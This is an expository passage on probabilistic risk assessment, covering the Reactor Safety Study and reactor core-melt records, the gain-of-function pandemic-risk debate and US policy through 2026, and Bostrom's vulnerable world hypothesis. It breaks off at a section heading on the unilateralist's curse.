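The Reactor Safety Study estimated that a reactor's core would melt once in 20,000 years of operation, or once in 200 years for 100 reactors. Most melts would kill nobody outside the plant, because the containment building would hold back most of the radioactivity for some time and much of the rest would stay in the ground. A melt would kill 1,000 people quickly only if a large release coincided with unfavourable weather and a large population nearby. After working through 140,000 combinations of these conditions, the team put the chance of such an accident at one in 100 million per reactor per year, or one in every 5,000 melts.

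The executive summary set the results beside other dangers in the United States.

| Event | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane crash | Once in 2 years | Once in 2,000 years |
| Fire | Once in 7 years | Once in 200 years |
| Explosion | Once in 16 years | Once in 120 years |
| Hurricane | Once in 5 years | Once in 25 years |
| Earthquake | Once in 20 years | Once in 50 years |
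| Meteorite | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 1 million years |
| 100 reactors | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 1 million years |

The famous comparison with meteorites is misleading in two ways. First, it counts only deaths soon after the accident. In the team's worst case, 3,300 people would die quickly, but *All About Meltdowns*, a page by the campaign group Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, points out that the study also predicted 45,000 fatal cancers over the next 50 years. Second, it sets counts of actual aeroplane crashes and hurricanes beside a figure for reactors that depended on a long chain of estimates, any of which could be wrong.

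The team said its probabilities might be five times too high or too low. For a core melt, that means a range of one in 4,000 to one in 100,000 per reactor-year.

### The Lewis review and the NRC's retreat

Congressman Morris Udall, who chaired the committee that oversaw the NRC, had misgivings about the study, especially its summary. In response, the NRC appointed seven reviewers in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis, choosing both critics and defenders of the study. They reported in September 1978.

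The reviewers found the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They called fault trees and event trees the best available tool for estimating accident probabilities, provided there were enough data. But they were certain the error bands were too narrow, though they could not say by how much. The data were sparse, and the study team had no reliable way to measure common-cause failures. The team had also extended its results from two plants to 100 without allowing for the differences between them.

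Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the central estimate was too high or too low because they found errors in both directions. Rasmussen's team had given operators no credit for improvising, as they did at Browns Ferry, which made reactors look more dangerous. The team's treatment of common-cause failures may have made them look safer. In an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said he thought Rasmussen agreed that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty.

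The consulting firm Science Applications, Inc. was more favourable to the study but reached a similar view of its error bars. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* argued that they were too small by a factor of 13 and that the study's estimate of the average risk was most likely 12 times too high.

On 18 January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, sent Congress a new policy statement withdrawing "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the study's executive summary (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable, though it still supported wider use of the method. Its staff could use the numbers to compare designs or rank accidents, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision.

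### What the study got right about Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal feedwater supply and shut down. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, so coolant drained as it would through a small leak in a pipe. A light in the control room led the operators to think the valve had closed. They also misread the other instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment building held and little radioactivity escaped.

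Rasmussen's team had pointed to the right kind of accident, although it had not analysed this reactor, which came from a different manufacturer than Surry's, or predicted this exact sequence. At Surry, leaks from holes between half an inch and two inches across contributed about seven times as much to the chance of a core melt as the largest pipe breaks did. Small holes were more likely, and the emergency cooling was hardly more reliable for them than for large breaks. The team also considered interruptions to normal operation and human error important, and it expected that a melted core would usually kill few people or none.

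In September 1978 Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and rules did not reflect these findings. The regulator was therefore neglecting the study's most useful result, its ranking of accidents, while the public argued about its least reliable one. The accident changed this, and NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), an official history, describes the study as "rescued by a major reactor accident".

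One accident is much weaker evidence about the overall rate. If the Reactor Safety Study's estimate was right, the chance of a core melt in at least one of the roughly 70 American plants then running was about 1 in 300 in any given year. Three Mile Island was therefore surprising, but it did not prove the estimate wrong.

### Predicted and observed core melts

The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so the study's rate implies about one core melt. There have been at least five: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The observed rate depends on which reactors and accidents one includes.

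| What to count | Core melts | Reactor-years, roughly | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every badly damaged core | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Only the water-cooled type that the study covered, Fukushima as one | 2 | 16,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Only American reactors | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| All types, Fukushima as one, plus four smaller partial melts | 7 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,900 |

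There are good arguments for several of these rows. Chernobyl's reactor had a design that Rasmussen's team never considered, so it is a poor test of the team's arithmetic, but someone asking how dangerous nuclear power has been should include it. The four smaller melts happened at Fermi 1 in Michigan, at Lucens in Switzerland and twice at Saint-Laurent in France. Most people leave them out because they damaged only a few fuel elements or involved experimental designs.

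At Fukushima, an earthquake cut the plant's connection to the grid, and a tsunami then flooded most of the diesel generators. Three reactors melted down within days of one another from the same cause, so counting them as three independent accidents would repeat the mistake of multiplying the probabilities of linked failures at an "AND" gate.

The third row is the fairest test of the study itself. At one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, 16,000 reactor-years should produce an average of 0.8 accidents, and the chance of two or more is about 19%. The record is compatible with the study's estimate, though it suggests a rate two or three times higher. Every row except the last falls within the team's range of one in 4,000 to one in 100,000, near the high-risk end. The risk was also not constant over the period any row covers, since many countries improved their plants after each major accident.

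The study was less accurate about causes. It identified the loss of both grid and diesel power as one of the main routes to a core melt, but it treated earthquakes as a negligible cause, estimating that they would lead to about one melt in ten million reactor-years. It also estimated that tidal waves would contribute little. These estimates were for American sites, not the coast of Japan. Even so, Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that earthquakes and fires were negligible.

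### Perrow's objection and the engineers' reply

The sociologist Charles Perrow saw a more basic problem than missing data. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will produce serious accidents however carefully people run them, because they combine two features. The first is a kind of complexity in which parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. The second is tight coupling, in which one step follows another too quickly for anyone to work out what is happening.

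A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a problem in one department can wait. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island, closed valves on the backup water supply, a stuck relief valve and a misleading indicator light were each minor, but together they created a situation the operators did not understand for hours. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they happen often.

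Perrow argued that adding safety devices may not help, because each one brings new connections that can fail in unexpected ways. He also argued that better management cannot resolve the conflict between tight coupling, which calls for strict central rules, and complexity, which requires people on the spot to use their own judgement. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power.

If he is right, an event tree leaves out the accidents that matter most. Lewis and colleagues accepted part of this argument. A reactor has perhaps billions of possible accident sequences, so no list can be complete, and some of the reviewers had a "nagging uncertainty" that an overlooked one would turn up. One of them, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that any such analysis could show with high confidence that the chance of a meltdown was far below the limit set by experience. But in the three years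 since the study, nobody had found a new sequence that would have doubled or tripled its estimate of the risk.

The later record limits how much the list can have missed. Core melts, including some that nobody foresaw, have happened perhaps two to five times as often as the team predicted. So Perrow was right that lists are incomplete, but for reactors the omissions have not made the estimate wrong by a factor of 100. His theory is hard to test against this record because he gave no way to calculate how often normal accidents should occur.

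Engineers also reply that the method's main value is in finding weak points, which does not depend on the overall number. At Surry, two valves in a row separated the reactor's high-pressure water from a low-pressure cooling system outside the containment building. One valve could stick open without any instrument showing it. If the other then broke, the low-pressure pipes would burst, the plant would lose part of its emergency cooling, and radioactivity could escape directly into the open air. The team calculated that testing each valve monthly would make this accident about 20 times less likely. By 1978 the reactors with this weakness had dealt with it.

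That improvement was worth making whether the true chance of the accident was four in a million, as the team thought, or ten times higher. Errors that affect every estimate equally leave the ranking unchanged, but an error in only one branch of the tree can distort it, as the low ranking of fires and earthquakes shows. Critics have found similar errors in later studies of individual plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) complains that these studies assume ageing does no damage, reactor vessels cannot fail and workers make far fewer mistakes than they do.

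### What the method needs

Reactors suit this kind of analysis unusually well. Nearly all the radioactivity is in the fuel, and a large release requires the fuel to melt, so analysts know which event to work back from. A technology that could do harm in many unrelated ways has no single event to work back from. Reactors also consist largely of pumps, valves and switches that other industries use and keep records on. Lewis and colleagues thought that where records are missing, analysts could still draw the tree and look for weak points, but should not feel pressure to put a number on everything.

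The system must also stay the same long enough for someone to analyse it. Rasmussen's team needed three years and warned against applying its results beyond 100 reactors and about five years. A similar study of software that changes every month would be out of date long before it was finished.

The method also handles deliberate attacks poorly. The Reactor Safety Study left out sabotage because its team found no convincing way to estimate the probability. Unlike faulty equipment, a saboteur can choose the worst moment to act and will look for another route if one is blocked. Anyone who adapts the method to deliberate misuse, as researchers have done for AI, needs some other way to estimate what attackers will try.

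Outsiders must also be able to check the work. Lewis and colleagues called the 1975 study "inscrutable" because readers could not follow its calculations from start to finish. In June 1989 the NRC appointed a committee of American and foreign experts to review the study's successor, according to an NRC account. The agency now combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgement, according to an NRC fact sheet.

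Above all, the method needs records of small failures to test it against, because waiting for disasters takes too long. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes the NRC's review of 19,400 reports of unusual events at American plants between 1969 and 1979. The agency identified 169 events that could have led to a serious accident and judged 52 of them significant, ranking Three Mile Island first and the Browns Ferry fire second. The NRC could do this only because plants had to report their mishaps, including those that harmed nobody.

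## Gain-of-function research: weighing pandemic risk against benefit

In 2014, scientists' estimates of how likely a laboratory handling dangerous pathogens was to start a pandemic differed by a factor of about 40 million. American laboratories of this kind had no accident record comparable to that of nuclear reactors, whose engineers can test their models against thousands of reported mishaps.

### The funding pause of 2014

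Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new trait or strengthens one it already has. Biologists do this routinely to learn what particular genes do, and most of the experiments endanger nobody. The dispute is about the few that could produce a pathogen able to cause a pandemic. A working group of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on such work, called these "gain-of-function research of concern" in *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016). Such experiments could create a pathogen that spreads easily among people and is likely to make many of them seriously ill or kill them.

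The controversy began when two research groups altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. In 2012, after an outcry over plans to publish the results, flu researchers voluntarily suspended some of this work. In the summer of 2014, several federal laboratories had safety incidents. None involved gain-of-function experiments, but they raised doubts about how safely any laboratory was handling pathogens.

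On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. It asked researchers to halt such work already under way. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) was to recommend a lasting policy, and NIH hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits.

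### Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby, who both supported the pause, showed what such an assessment might look like. They considered a laboratory working on a flu virus that was both deadly and transmissible, and assumed it operated at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment.

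1. Someone in the laboratory becomes infected. Federal records showed four such infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year.
2. The infection escapes into the community and spreads around the world. One simulation put the chance of uncontrolled spread at 10–20%, and simpler models ranged from 5% to 60%. Lipsitch and Inglesby treated escape and global spread as a single step, because nobody has ever stopped a readily transmissible flu once it was widespread.
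3. The pandemic infects 24–38% of the world's seven billion people, as past flu pandemics did.
4. Between 1% and 60% of those infected die. The upper figure is close to the death rate among people known to have caught H5N1 from birds.

Multiplying the first two numbers gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year. The other two give 20 million to 1.6 billion deaths per pandemic. *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015) corrected the lower figure, which the original article had put at 2 million. Multiplying the chance of a pandemic by the death toll gives an expected 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory per year.

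Most of that range comes from the death rate, which varies by a factor of 60, and the chance of spread, which varies by a factor of 12. The infection rate is less certain than it appears. One NIH institute's laboratories recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker per year. At that rate, a laboratory with ten full-time workers would have an infection about every ten years, compared with every 500 years based on the federal figures.

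Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote that their result might be too high, partly because many of these laboratories have better equipment and partly because a virus adapted to ferrets might spread poorly among people. It might also be too low, since some countries have weaker safety standards. They offered the calculation as an illustration for others to challenge.

### Fouchier's reply

Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam had done one of the two H5N1 studies, challenged nearly every number. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, he argued that average figures were a poor guide to a facility built for this research. His staff were vaccinated against the virus, worked through airtight gloves in sealed cabinets, and handled animals only when working in pairs. Anyone who might have been exposed would receive antiviral drugs and go into quarantine.

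Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) answered him point by point in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*. The table compares his adjustments for a ten-worker laboratory with their objections.

| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by about | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Count only infections with viruses, and count workers instead of laboratories | 14 | The record is too short, and many approved workers spend little time in the laboratory |
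| Sealed cabinets, training and work in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccination | 3 | The 0.2% rate already reflects vaccination for many pathogens |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | The 0.2% rate already reflects prompt treatment too |
| Vaccinated and treated workers give off less virus | 100 | 5 to 8 is more realistic, and only if someone notices the infection in time |
| Quarantine | 100 | No data support the number, and an unnoticed case would not be in quarantine |
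| A ferret-adapted virus spreads less well among people | 2 | The experiments were meant to show what could happen in people |

Together these adjustments divide the estimated risk by about 40 million. Fouchier concluded that an infection from his laboratory would spread to others less than once every 33 billion years, and pointed out that the Earth is only about 5 billion years old. He also thought the assumed death toll was unrealistic, partly because doctors may never record mild cases of H5N1.

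The first row shows how much an estimate can depend on a short record. None of the four infections involved a virus, so Fouchier put the rate of viral infections below one in 2,044 laboratory-years. But by the 3/n rule, seeing no cases in 2,044 laboratory-years rules out only rates above about 0.15%, not much lower than the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby used. Another factor of about three in that row came from counting everyone with permission to enter a laboratory as if they worked there.

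A bigger problem is that Fouchier multiplied the effects of his safeguards as if each would work whether or not the others did. Three accidents at the CDC that came to light in 2014 show how several safeguards can fail together, the kind of common-cause failure that reactor engineers learned to look for. In each, infectious material left a high-containment laboratory because staff wrongly believed it was harmless or did not know it was contaminated. That laboratory's safety cabinets could not protect workers in the laboratory that received the material, and those workers had no reason to take antivirals or go into quarantine.

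Suppose that one laboratory infection in 100 happens this way and no safeguard can stop it from spreading. Those cases alone would give each infection an average chance of spreading of 0.01 × 5% to 0.01 × 60%, or 0.05% to 0.6%. That is 200 times Fouchier's figure, even if his safeguards work perfectly in the other 99 cases. Ord and colleagues' point about particle colliders also applies here. If there is one chance in 1,000 that Fouchier is wrong and that the lowest estimate from Lipsitch and Inglesby is right, the risk is at least one in ten million a year, over 3,000 times what he calculated.

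None of this makes 1.6 million deaths a year a good estimate. Fouchier was right that his laboratory was safer than average. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that an assessment should consider its precautions, but left impartial assessors to decide how much weight to give them.

Klotz (2015), in a letter to the same journal, varied only the infection rate. If each laboratory has a 0.2% chance per year of an infection that reaches the community, 30 laboratories have a 45% chance of at least one in ten years. The chance falls to about 6% at a tenth of that rate and to 0.03% at Fouchier's rate. Even at this lowest rate, Klotz calculated 4,200 expected deaths, because a pandemic might kill 140 million people. Careful containment therefore doesn't make the risk negligible unless there is also good reason to think the virus would not spread.

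### Gryphon's relative risks

Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, presented Gryphon's eight-month study to the NSABB. His team used fault trees to work out how laboratory accidents could infect someone. They used other models to estimate whether the first cases would die out or escape local control, and how many people a pandemic would kill. They ran the models for both natural and modified strains and compared the results.

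In the models, most lab accidents with even the most contagious flu viruses caused no local outbreak, and most local outbreaks caused no pandemic. A modified flu virus posed a greater pandemic risk than any known natural strain only if it spread as well as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of those it infected. With any other combination of traits, its total risk was lower than that of the natural 1918 virus.

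NIH had asked for the absolute risk as well, the actual chance of an accident. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) explain in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* that the data were too poor to estimate it. Human error accounted for most of the risk, because people make mistakes far more often than equipment breaks. In one scenario, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. Yet Gryphon found only one set of data on human error in biological laboratories, a study of bites suffered by veterinary technicians in Minnesota, so it had to borrow most of its error rates from nuclear power and aerospace. It also lacked a count of the country's high-containment laboratories, because nobody knew how many there were.

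Relative risk avoids part of this problem. Suppose a model gives a natural strain a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of starting a pandemic and a modified strain a 5-in-10,000 chance. If staff make ten times as many mistakes as modeled, both chances are ten times higher, but the modified strain is still five times as likely to start one. The comparison is reliable as long as the error changes both risks by the same factor.

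Relative risk doesn't show whether either risk is acceptable. A fivefold increase in a one-in-a-billion risk matters much less than a fivefold increase in a one-in-a-thousand risk. Ritterson and Casagrande acknowledge that without absolute numbers, the policy debate kept returning to how much risk was acceptable to begin with. The choice of baseline also matters. A virus could be less dangerous than the 1918 strain and still kill millions. Gryphon chose natural strains as its baseline because many alternative experiments use them, but other alternatives, such as computer modelling, cannot infect anyone. Relative risk is therefore most useful when it compares a new technology with an activity that people already accept and that is the real alternative.

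*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* nevertheless uses absolute probabilities. It takes from Gryphon's report a yearly chance of 0.002% to 0.1% that an accident in American gain-of-function research would cause a pandemic. It doubles this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies by four on the assumption that three-quarters of the research happens abroad, which gives a yearly chance of 0.016% to 0.8% worldwide.

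The American figure gives a rough check on the earlier dispute. NIH funded 15 laboratories to do such work, half of Klotz's 30. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate, those 15 would together have a 0.15% to 1.5% chance of causing a pandemic each year, somewhat above the range from Gryphon's report. If they were all as safe as Fouchier believed his laboratory to be, their chance would be less than 1/40,000 of the bottom of Gryphon's range. Gryphon's data were weak, but they fit the critics' estimate much better than Fouchier's.

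Gryphon estimated that if someone secretly infected a member of the public once every 50 to 200 years, the risk would match that from all laboratory accidents. Such rare attacks could match the accident risk because laboratory workers are under medical supervision after an accident, while a member of the public infected in secret would not be. Casagrande concluded from the record of past thefts and attacks that security deserved as much attention as safety.

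### Why the benefits had no number

Gryphon collected the published arguments for and against this research, contacted the people who had made them, and interviewed scientists who worked on vaccines, drugs and disease surveillance. It then judged whether each approach offered something that other methods could not. For example, it found some gain-of-function work on coronaviruses "critical" for developing animals in which to study the disease and test treatments. In other cases, alternative methods could provide similar information. Gryphon did not use these judgements to estimate how many lives the research would save.

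Risks were easier to add up than benefits because they all took the form of infections and deaths. The research might help someone choose a vaccine strain or explain how a virus jumps between species, and these benefits have no obvious common unit. The value of an experiment also depends on what scientists would have learned by spending the money differently. Surveillance provides almost no results for checking whether the research helps, since nobody has ever identified a pandemic flu strain before the pandemic began.

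Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted funders to compare whole portfolios of research, one with the dangerous experiments and one with the same money spent on other flu research and public health. An experiment should get credit only for the extra benefit it brings. This rules out the common defence that basic research often has unforeseen benefits, because safer research has them too. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis from 2016, traces the argument to the Nuremberg Code, written to protect human subjects, under which researchers should seek the same benefit by less risky means where they can.

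Defenders of the research had some evidence of practical use. CDC specialists had sent teams to Cambodia after finding genetic changes in viruses there that the ferret experiments had linked to transmission. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that nobody knew whether this had led to better decisions, because nobody had shown that those changes predict a pandemic in people.

The exchange also showed why risk and benefit should be assessed together. Fouchier argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread poorly among people, which lowers the risk. But if ferrets are a poor guide to people, the experiments are also less useful as a warning. Lipsitch and Inglesby gave a simplified example in which only a quarter of the viruses made in ferrets would be dangerous to people. The risk would fall to a quarter of their estimate, but three out of four alerts based on the experiments would concern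 a virus unlikely to cause much harm. Fouchier answered that biologists can still learn from ferrets how airborne transmission works, just as they have learned about immunity from mice. This fairly defends the research as basic science, but it gives up much of the claim that the results can warn of particular outbreaks.

A paired assessment applies the same assumptions to risk and benefit, so even rough numbers can show how large a benefit the research needs. Fouchier noted that natural flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, a yearly chance of roughly 3.3%. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, one laboratory adds between 0.01% and 0.1% to the yearly chance of a pandemic. If natural and laboratory pandemics would be equally deadly, the laboratory's work would have to reduce the expected harm from natural ones by between 0.3% and 3% to offset the risk. On Fouchier's estimate of the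 laboratory risk, almost any benefit would be enough. Nobody had a reliable figure for the reduction, and it was impossible to derive one from Gryphon's judgements that some approaches were "critical".

### From extra review to a ban

The NSABB's working group recommended in May 2016 that research of concern receive an additional review before funding. It accepted that some experiments should not go ahead because their benefits could not justify their risks. It also wanted the rules to cover privately funded work, and it wanted the government to consider collecting data on laboratory accidents.

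The government adopted the extra review in 2017, when it also lifted the pause, and has since changed the rules several times.

| Measure | Research covered | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Funding pause, October 2014 | Work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals | No new federal money |
| Review framework, December 2017 | Enhanced pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people | Federal review before funding |
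| Executive order, May 2025 | Work that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" | Federally funded work suspended |
| Policy of July 2026 | Work that could change a pathogen in any of seven listed ways and seriously harm society | Ban on clear cases, outside review of uncertain ones |

Under the 2017 framework, outsiders could not check how officials weighed risk against benefit. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* describes reports in January 2019 that the health department had approved new experiments without telling the public or explaining how it had decided.

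President Trump's May 2025 executive order led to the July 2026 policy, which also stopped federal funding for mirror organisms. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. If it is unclear whether the ban covers a project, the scientists and their institution must submit a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous. A single outside board then has about 90 days to advise the funding agency. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the projects whose scientists said the rules did not apply. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November. The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies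 issue their guidance and set up the reviews.

Simon Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of the research, welcomed the ban. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), he particularly approved of the case-by-case review, since no list can anticipate every dangerous experiment. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the categories were too broad and that a ban could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports similar worries among infectious disease specialists.

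Both sides are again weighing risk against benefit, but the policy contains no estimate of either. One of its criteria is whether experts would expect a dangerous result with "non-trivial likelihood," but it doesn't define how likely that is. Gryphon's results suggest a narrower list than the policy's, since Gryphon found that most single changes to a flu virus left it less dangerous than the 1918 strain. The policy also requires that the result could seriously harm society, and how much this narrows the list will depend on the reviewers.

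It is hard to find a decision that the risk estimates clearly changed. The government announced the 2014 pause two months before Lipsitch and Inglesby published their estimate. Similar calculations already in print may have added to the pressure for a pause, but the laboratory incidents were the immediate cause. The 2017 framework is the most likely example of a decision the estimates influenced. It covered only pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, much like the combination that stood out in Gryphon's models. But Lipsitch and Inglesby had already used those two traits to define the dangerous research in 2014, so Gryphon's work probably strengthened the case for criteria that critics were already using.

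Estimating the risk revealed a lack of data on laboratory accidents. Ritterson and Casagrande called for a national system for reporting accidents and near misses, modelled on the one American aviation set up after a 1974 crash near Washington killed 92 people. Another airline had narrowly avoided the same accident weeks earlier but warned only its own pilots. The NSABB supported the idea, but the White House guidance of January 2017 left it out. The 2026 policy requires institutions to report risky research to their funders, but it does not create a national record of laboratory accidents.

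## The urn of inventions and other simple models of why dangerous technologies get built

Lipsitch and Inglesby used infection records to estimate the danger of one kind of experiment. Other researchers have tried to explain why people build technologies that could destroy them, using models that need almost no data. Three of these models, which describe an urn, a group of well-meaning decision-makers and a race, have shaped how people talk about technology policy.

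### Bostrom's urn and the easy bomb

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do moderate harm or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy.

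In his main example, one fact about physics is different. A nuclear bomb needs no scarce uranium or plutonium, and anyone can set one off by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. In that world, Szilard would have had to persuade other physicists to keep quiet. Few would have listened without a reason, but giving one would have spread the secret. A government could have closed every physics department, but some students would have worked out why. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, but probably only after several cities had been destroyed.

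A tiny fraction of people could devastate civilization with such a bomb. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the punishment, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He counts civilization as devastated if at least 15% of the world's population dies or something equally bad happens. Today 15% is 1.2 billion people, so 1,200 attacks that each killed a million would be enough.

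The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

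He describes four types of vulnerability, each with an imaginary example.

| Type | Example | How the disaster happens | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nuclear bombs | A few malicious people can each do enormous harm | Policing that stops them in advance |
| 2a | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate | Powerful states have strong reasons to attack | An authority above states |
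| 2b | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Billions of people each do a little harm for their own benefit | Rules that every state enforces |
| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the Earth | Everyone believes the technology is safe | More caution, if everyone with the technology is careful |

The last type differs from the others in whether better coordination would have helped. Suppose the physicists of 1945 had calculated a 1% chance that the Trinity test would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to be sure. They might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Bostrom would class a resulting disaster as type 2a, because rivalry would have led them to accept a known risk.

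### How the risk accumulates

If each draw independently has a 0.1% chance of being a black ball, the chance of drawing at least one in 1,000 draws is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. The chance is only about 10% over 100 draws, but more than 99.99% over 10,000. A small risk per draw that never falls makes a black ball nearly certain eventually, which is the main reason the urn worries people.

The 0.1% is an illustration, and it is hard to replace with an estimate because nobody has defined a draw. If every patent is a draw, there have been millions of safe draws, and by the 3/n rule the risk per draw must be at most a few in a million. If only technologies as fundamental as nuclear fission qualify, there may have been about 30 draws, which rules out only risks above roughly 10%. Both limits are weaker than they look because, as with the Trinity test, only survivors can count the draws.

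*A toy model for technological existential risk* uses a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which first treats every possible level of risk per draw as equally likely, then updates on the record. After n safe draws, the chance of at least one black ball in the next m is m/(n + m + 1). A thousand safe draws would leave about a 50% chance of disaster in the next thousand. But the rule also implies that the first invention had a 50% chance of ending civilization, which is hard to believe. The post warns that the model may be too naive.

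The assumption of independent draws is just as doubtful. Suppose there is an even chance that the urn contains no black balls and an even chance that each draw carries a 0.2% risk. The risk on the first draw is still 0.1%, but the risk over 1,000 draws is 43%, instead of the 63% for independent draws, because there is an even chance that no draw would ever cause a disaster.

Inventions can also change how dangerous other inventions are. A good vaccine can turn a deadly virus into a manageable one, so drawing a white ball can lighten the balls still in the urn. If protection arrived in time for half of all black balls, the risk over 1,000 draws would fall to 39%. Other inventions increase the danger, as when a published virus genome becomes more dangerous once anyone can buy a machine that makes DNA. Bostrom recognizes these connections and suggests imagining strings between some of the balls,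 but with the strings added, a simple formula no longer gives the risk.

### Universal surveillance and the danger of a world government

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing and global governance. He thinks stopping all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, but he supports avoiding particular technologies, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium.

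Changing people's motives would do little to reduce the risk from bombs that are easy to build. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. Halving it would help only if the number of attackers needed for a disaster lay between the new total and the old one. The number needed could be one person or thousands. If it is equally likely to fall in any of four successive powers of ten, the chance that it falls within a particular factor of two is about 7.5%, since a factor of two covers about 0.3 of one power of ten, and 0.3/4 is 0.075.

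That leaves policing and global governance. To show what sufficient policing might look like, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would analyse the recordings and alert officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Many dangers would also require a global authority, because one country that refused to monitor its citizens could endanger everyone. Bostrom lists serious objections to both measures and does not say whether the world should adopt them.

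In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok argues that a government with such powers could easily increase the risk of devastation. States have come closest to killing on the scale Bostrom has in mind, often within their own borders. The Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20% of Cambodia's people. A world government would have to crush resistance to stay in power. It would also have good reason to suppress inventions that threatened its position while developing weapons and surveillance for itself. Tabarrok also doubts that it would solve the problems Bostrom wants it to. Governments can already discourage pollution within their own borders, yet many subsidize fossil fuels.

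One commenter on the essay replied that Bostrom calls universal surveillance necessary only if a biological technology would let one malicious person kill billions. That reading is correct, and Bostrom also shares Tabarrok's main fear, that a bad ideology might capture a world government and never give it up. But Bostrom adds that people might need the surveillance system within hours or days of learning of a black ball, so they would have to build it beforehand. They would then face the dangers Tabarrok describes without knowing whether a black ball existed.

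The two risks need comparing, and Bostrom leaves that to others. Suppose black balls carry a 10% risk of devastation per century and the system would prevent nine-tenths of it. The system would make the world safer only if its own chance of causing devastation was below 9% per century. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either risk. Tabarrok's historical cases show that the risk from the system is not negligible, but they come from national governments, and there has never been a world government to study.

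### The unilateralist's curse

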